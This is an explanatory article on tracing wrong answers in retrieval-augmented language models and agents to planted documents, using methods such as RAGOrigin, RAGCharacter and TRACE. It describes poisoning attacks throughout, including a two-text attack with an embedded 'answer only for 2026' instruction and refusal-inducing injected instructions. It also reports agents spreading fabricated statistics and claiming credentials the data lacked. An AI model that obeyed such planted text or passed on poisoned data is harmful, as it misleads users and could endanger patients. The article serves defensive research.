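Removing any one page leaves the answer at 30 mg, so a single-document test gives all three pages an influence of zero. The analyst might wrongly conclude that the model invented the dose. Removing pages B and C together corrects the answer.

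Shapley values also identify both false pages. To compute them, an analyst scores the answer 1 if it is 30 mg and 0 otherwise, then adds the pages one at a time in every possible order. The score rises from 0 to 1 when the first false page is added. B comes before C in half of the orders, so B and C each get a value of 1/2, and A gets zero.

An analyst can often test every combination of three documents, which have eight, or five, which have 32, but twenty documents have over a million. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces answers to passages in long texts, reports that Shapley methods are slow or inaccurate at that scale. It uses a guided search instead of testing every combination, and combines several contribution scores to reduce errors. ContextCite, another tracing method, removes random sets of passages and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as datamodels do with training records.

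By contrast, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs two planted texts. The first lists Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive for 2024 and Sam Altman for 2026, and gives the current year as 2024. The second is an instruction to answer only for 2026. Neither text produces the false answer alone, so removing either one corrects it. Testing the model on one document at a time would therefore miss this attack, although it would catch both false dosing pages.

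The analyst also has to decide whether to repeat the search. If the analyst deletes page B from the knowledge base and asks the question again, the retriever replaces it with the next-best match, which could be another planted page. The analyst should therefore keep the other pages fixed when measuring B's influence, but rerun the whole system, including the search, when checking that a repair works.

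### Retrieved, cited and decisive documents

Some systems shorten the list of retrieved documents to fit the prompt, so a retrieved document may never reach the model. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) therefore records both the texts the retriever found and those that entered the prompt.

A citation is weaker evidence than a removal test. The model writes citations as part of its answer, so it can cite a page that didn't affect the answer or leave out one that did. In the hospital example, the assistant could answer "30 mg" and cite page A.

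Matching words is also unreliable. Cui and Liu give the example of a system that names Sydney as Australia's capital after reading three texts. The first correctly names Canberra, the second says Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and the third falsely says Sydney is the capital. A search for "Sydney" finds the second and third texts, but only the third supports the error.

RAGCharacter looks for the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. It first hides the answer where it appears in the highest-ranked matching text and runs the model again. If the error remains, the method hides whole texts, then sentences, then phrases, and keeps the part whose removal weakens the error most. Finally, it repeatedly halves that part to find a shorter one that still matters. With the default limits, this takes at most about 30 model runs per round, for up to three rounds.

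Text hidden in one round stays hidden in later rounds. In the hospital example, RAGCharacter could hide the claim on page B in one round and the claim on page C in the next. Three rounds might not be enough if five planted pages each support the same answer.

Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter with two question collections, five attacks and six language models. They report that, of the methods compared, it best balanced finding the planted words against flagging too much other text. However, they score overlap with the planted words using a span that RAGCharacter picks by fixed text-matching rules, not the span it finds by hiding text and rerunning the model. These scores therefore don't directly measure how well the method finds the words that caused the error.

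### How RAGOrigin works

Zhang and colleagues developed RAGOrigin to find planted texts among millions without access to the retriever's or the model's parameters. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported.

To narrow down which texts may have caused a wrong answer, RAGOrigin ranks the whole knowledge base by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into batches, each with as many texts as the system normally retrieves. It gives the model one batch at a time and checks whether the wrong answer comes back. The search stops once half of the batches tested have failed to produce it. With batches of five, if the first two produce the wrong answer and the next two don't, the search stops with 20 candidates.

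This step catches planted texts that ranked just too low to be retrieved for the original answer. Deleting only the top five would let those texts move up and cause the same error again.

**Scoring responsibility.** Each candidate u gets three scores:

- **ES(u)** is its similarity to the question according to the retriever.
- **SC(u)** is the average log probability that a language model gives to the words of the question after reading u.
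- **GC(u)** is the average log probability that the model gives to the words of the wrong answer after reading u and the question.

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean over the candidates and dividing by its standard deviation. It then averages them:

$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}.$$

Only GC measures a text's effect on the answer, and it does so by showing the model that text alone. Both false dosing pages would therefore score highly, even though removing either one would not change the answer. RAGOrigin still classified at least 96 percent of candidates correctly in the attack that needs two texts. The similarity scores probably helped, because both texts begin with the target question.

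RAGOrigin uses the k-means algorithm to divide the candidate texts into two clusters by score, then flags the cluster with the higher average. This avoids having to choose a cutoff, but k-means makes two clusters even if all the candidates are clean or all are planted. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the narrowing step and clustered only the top five texts, the method missed 48 percent of the planted texts in one basic attack and 80 percent in another, probably because the top five were often all planted, leaving no clean texts to separate them from.

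Before using RAGOrigin, the operator should check whether the documents caused the error. Zhang and colleagues ask the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. This check correctly identified 97 percent of errors that occurred without an attack. It can't distinguish a planted text from a legitimate but outdated one, because removing either could change the answer.

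### Accuracy, cost and comparison with other methods

The main experiments used five question-answering datasets with knowledge bases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Zhang and colleagues ran nine attacks, planted five texts per question and traced 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of the clean candidate texts and missed at most about 1 percent of the planted ones. After they deleted the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time.

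Tracing an error took between 1.3 and 2.2 seconds on eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in language-model fees. Accuracy stayed at or above 98 percent with a knowledge base of 16.7 million texts. On Natural Questions, one of the five datasets, it was at least 97 percent against three attacks designed to evade RAGOrigin.

The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions. Five of the attacks make the system give a false answer, and four make it refuse to answer.

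| Method | False-answer attacks | Refusal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin | 98–100% | 100% |
| RAGForensics | 97–98% | 29–45% |
| ContextCite | 66–74% | 64–76% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 51–64% | 50–54% |

The filter in the last row missed every planted text but still scored over 50 percent, because about half of the candidates were harmless. ContextCite's scores are only modestly better than this baseline.

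RAGForensics, an earlier system, asks a language model whether each text supports the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute its failures on the refusal attacks to instructions inside the planted texts, which also mislead the model doing the checking. An investigator who uses a language model to read the evidence will probably face the same problem.

The comparison is less fair to ContextCite, which estimates how much each passage contributed to an answer. The test counts a low score for a planted text as an error, even if that text had no effect on the answer. A high RAGOrigin score also doesn't prove that someone planted a text, because a page written in good faith could score highly if it repeats the attacker's claim.

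### Checking documents before the model answers

RAGOrigin needs a reported error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present TRACE, which checks retrieved documents before the system answers. For each word or word fragment in a document, it calculates

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\| \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \right\|,$$

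where xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the fragment and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". A large value means that a small change to the fragment would strongly affect the probability of that phrase. TRACE looks for influential phrases that recur across documents, then repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase as y. If influential words recur again, it raises an alert.

The method needs access to the model's gradients, so customers of a closed service can't use it. It is also likely to miss an attack that relies on one or two documents, because even its most sensitive reported setting requires a phrase to appear in three.

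With Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE detected 95 to 99 percent of attacks in about 1.2 seconds each, while RAGForensics detected 92 to 96 percent in about 9 seconds. Those results come from the most sensitive setting, which raises more false alarms than the stricter ones. A more balanced setting detected 88 percent of attacks and flagged 13 percent of harmless searches, averaged over three models and three datasets.

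Honest sources often agree, and TRACE can wrongly flag this agreement as an attack. Chen and colleagues collected 17 searches in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and the false alarm rate on these rose to 39 percent. An operator could use TRACE to choose answers for further checks, but used alone it would block too many good answers.

### Agents that use tools, memory and other agents

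An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions such as searching the web, running code or sending messages, and uses the results to choose the next action. A false document can therefore affect many steps before the final answer.

Suppose one agent reads a false dosing page and saves "30 mg" to its memory. A second agent reads that note and writes a treatment plan. Deleting only the page won't change the plan, because the note remains. To trace the plan to the page, the analyst has to remove the page and everything derived from it, or restart the first agent from just before it read the page.

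An agent restarted without the false page may also act differently. It might search again and find another copy, or it might find the correct dose. The page's influence includes these later choices, so the analyst should let the agent continue instead of deleting one line from the old record and keeping the rest.

### Poisoned datasets in AI-run research

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, studied agents that find and analyse data for themselves. They altered genuine datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and added misleading descriptions. One dataset covered traffic stops in Philadelphia up to 2018. They extended it to 2024 with fabricated records in which the rate of stops for Black drivers fell, and made a second version in which it rose.

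They then asked three agents to research each topic: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The requests didn't mention any dataset. To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept the altered files in private repositories that looked public to the agents. Three agents, five topics, two versions, three ways of wording the request and five repetitions gave 450 runs.

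The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84 percent of runs. False statistics appeared in 46 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the wording of the request. False conclusions appeared in 61 percent of runs with a short, neutral request and in 27 percent of runs with a detailed request for critical analysis. Part of that drop came from agents not downloading the dataset rather than recognising the problem.

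Agents noticed something wrong in only 27 of 450 runs (6 percent). In 23 of those, they blamed poor methods or reporting errors instead of deliberate manipulation. Some agents also claimed credentials that the poisoned dataset didn't have, such as pre-registration of the study. Others questioned the genuine dataset because the poisoned one's description criticised it. Leaving out the poisoned dataset could therefore restore the genuine one's influence.

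The attack fully succeeded in 49.6 percent of runs, without any warning from the agent. Gyevnár and colleagues describe these as runs with false conclusions, but their scoring rule also counts runs in which only the statistics were false, so the share with an unqualified false conclusion may be lower.

All 450 runs also used a poisoned dataset, so the study doesn't directly measure how often agents would have reached the same conclusions without one. The two opposite versions partly make up for this because they succeeded at similar rates, 58 and 60 percent counting partial successes. That would be unlikely if the agents' conclusions didn't depend on the data.

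In another 450 runs, the researchers tested two defences. One told the agent to act as a careful, critical scientist. The other added an audit of each dataset's origin, with checks for published papers that used it, signs of popularity, statistical oddities, disagreement with similar datasets and possible manipulation.

| Instructions | Used the poisoned dataset | Attack at least partly succeeded | Agent noticed a problem |
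|---|---|---|---|
| Short request only | 86% | 77% | 8% |
| Careful scientist | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Careful scientist and audit | 40% | 9% | 77% |

No attack fully succeeded when the audit was used, and the audit wrongly advised against genuine datasets in only three runs. Disagreement with similar datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating. An attacker could weaken this check by inventing data for years that no genuine dataset covers. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapted to the audit.

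### Finding the step that caused a failure

When several agents work together, the agent that gives the wrong answer may have received the error from another. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and others collected records of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent and step responsible. Language models that read the records identified the agent with at most 53.5 percent accuracy and the step with at most 14.2 percent. Newer models may do better, but reading a record doesn't test what would have happened if a step had gone differently.

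An analyst can test this by restarting the system from saved points. Suppose 50 restarts from just before step 7 produce 10 failures, while 50 restarts from just after it produce 45. Step 7 then raised the failure rate from 20 to 90 percent. If the agent read a web page in that step, the analyst can repeat the step without the page to see whether the page was responsible. These tests should run in an isolated copy of the system so that the agent doesn't send the same email or payment again.

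### Repeated runs and complete logs

Language models often choose words partly at random, so the same documents can lead to different answers. Suppose an agent reaches a false conclusion in 60 percent of runs with a document and 20 percent without it. The document's influence on the failure rate is 40 percentage points. A single pair of runs would show a failure with the document and a success without it only 48 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.8). With 50 runs of each kind, the estimated influence has a margin of error of about 18 points.

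As with retraining, a single changed result can wrongly implicate a clean document. The analyst should compare failure rates over many runs and judge answers by their meaning, since "30 mg" and "thirty milligrams" are the same error.

Repeating a run requires a complete log. Cui and Liu save the ranked search results, the full prompt, the answer and the position of each document in the prompt. For an agent, the log must also include every tool call and its result, every change to memory, every message between agents, and the model version and settings. RAGOrigin stayed accurate when Zhang and colleagues added ten relevant texts per question to the knowledge base after the error, but it can't find a planted page that the attacker has already deleted.
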